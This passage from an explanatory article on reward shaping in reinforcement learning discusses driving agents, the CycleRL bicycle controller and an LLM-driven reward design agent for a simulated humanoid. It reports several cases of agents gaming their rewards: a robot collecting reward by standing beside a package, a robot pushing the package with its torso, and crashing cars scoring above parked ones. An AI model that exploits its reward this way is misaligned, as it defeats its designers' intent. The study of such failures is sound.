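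Even so, they found no catastrophic loops in the driving papers. They reason that designers would have noticed a car going in circles and changed the reward. All eight teams that described how they designed their rewards had trained an agent, looked at its behaviour, adjusted the reward and tried again. If this is typical, loops are probably more common during development than in published results.

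Trial and error is less likely to catch a fault that doesn't look absurd. In one of the papers, a racing car's reward encouraged it to keep to the middle of the track, even where another line would have been faster. Knox and colleagues also compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Without discounting, seven of the nine reward functions they could test gave the car that crashed a higher return.

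### A bicycle and a humanoid robot in 2026

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CycleRL*, trained a controller in simulation and transferred it to a real bicycle. Its reward at each step is a weighted sum of five terms:

| Term | Weight | Reward before weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Staying up | 1 | 1 |
| Speed | 3 | exp(−0.25 × speed error) |
| Heading | 5 | exp(−0.1 × heading error) |
| Effort | 1 | minus the size of the action |
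| Smoothness | 2 | minus the change in the action |

None of these terms is a potential difference. The first three reward the bicycle's current state, and they can accrue throughout an attempt, which lasts up to 64 seconds. In simulation, the controller kept the bicycle balanced in 99.9% of tests, with an average heading error of about 1 degree.

The 1998 loop can't occur in this task because there is no distant goal and so no progress to reward. The controller's task is simply to match the commanded speed and direction at every step. Liu and colleagues call the sum a reward shaping mechanism, but in the terms of the 1999 theorem nearly all of it is base reward.

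The reward still has a familiar weakness, because by Liu and colleagues' formula a motionless bicycle gets 47% of the maximum speed reward when its target is 3 metres per second. They set the weights for speed and heading well above the weight for staying up, to keep the agent from settling on a "stand-still" policy. They chose these weights by judgement, and the theorem can't be used to choose them, because changing the weights changes the task.

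*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that handles both text and images to write rewards. The model divides an instruction into subtasks, writes a program that adds up a reward for each, trains agents with several versions and analyzes videos of the results. It then revises the program and repeats the process, which automates the trial and error of the driving papers.

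In one test, a simulated humanoid had to walk to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target. The sample program includes a term equal to 1 minus the distance to the package. The robot earns this term at every step, so it can keep collecting reward by standing beside the package. A potential based on the same distance would reward the approach only once. With the sample program, the other terms have to make pushing more rewarding than waiting.

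With an early version of the reward, the robot moved the package to the target but leaned on it with its torso. The system then used the videos to change the program so that moving the package earned reward only while both hands were touching it. A separate model's rating of how well the robot followed the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68. Potential-based shaping could not have made this correction, because leaning was a perfectly good way to complete the original task.

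In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball kept the robot from exploring throws at the basket. Lee and colleagues saw this consistently and list it as an unsolved limitation. Matarić's robots had a similar problem when they kept grasping pucks instead of taking them home.

### Why designers do without potentials

Few designers say why they shape rewards without using potentials. The plainest reason, given in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), is that shaping works. The survey acknowledges that shaping can lower the best performance an agent can reach. For example, a car rewarded for safety and for staying in its lane may end up following a slow vehicle indefinitely. The survey still recommends shaping, with careful checks for side effects, until a better way of learning emerges, but it doesn't explain why designers shouldn't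 use potentials in the meantime.

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a language model writes the rewards. They may include penalties for making no progress and don't correct for discounting, so the paper says they carry no guarantee. It warns that a bonus at every step can make an agent prolong an episode, and notes that a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can't accumulate this way. A one-time bonus can still change which route the agent prefers, but it removes the simplest kind of loop without requiring a potential.

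*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* points out that the 1999 theorem does not cover Eureka and Text2Reward, two well-known systems in which language models write reward programs, so a bad suggestion from the model can change the optimal policy. It recommends that developers of such systems either use potentials or explain why they need something more general.

Many of the rewards in this section are meant to change the agent's preferences, which a potential difference can't do, so there is a good reason not to use one. CycleRL aims for smooth steering, and Lee and colleagues wanted the robot to use its hands. The case for potentials is much stronger when a reward is only a hint, like a step score for a mathematics problem or a bonus for keeping to the middle of the lane. To tell the two kinds of reward apart, a designer has to write down the base reward separately, as Knox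 and colleagues recommend, and report the agent's return with and without the hints.
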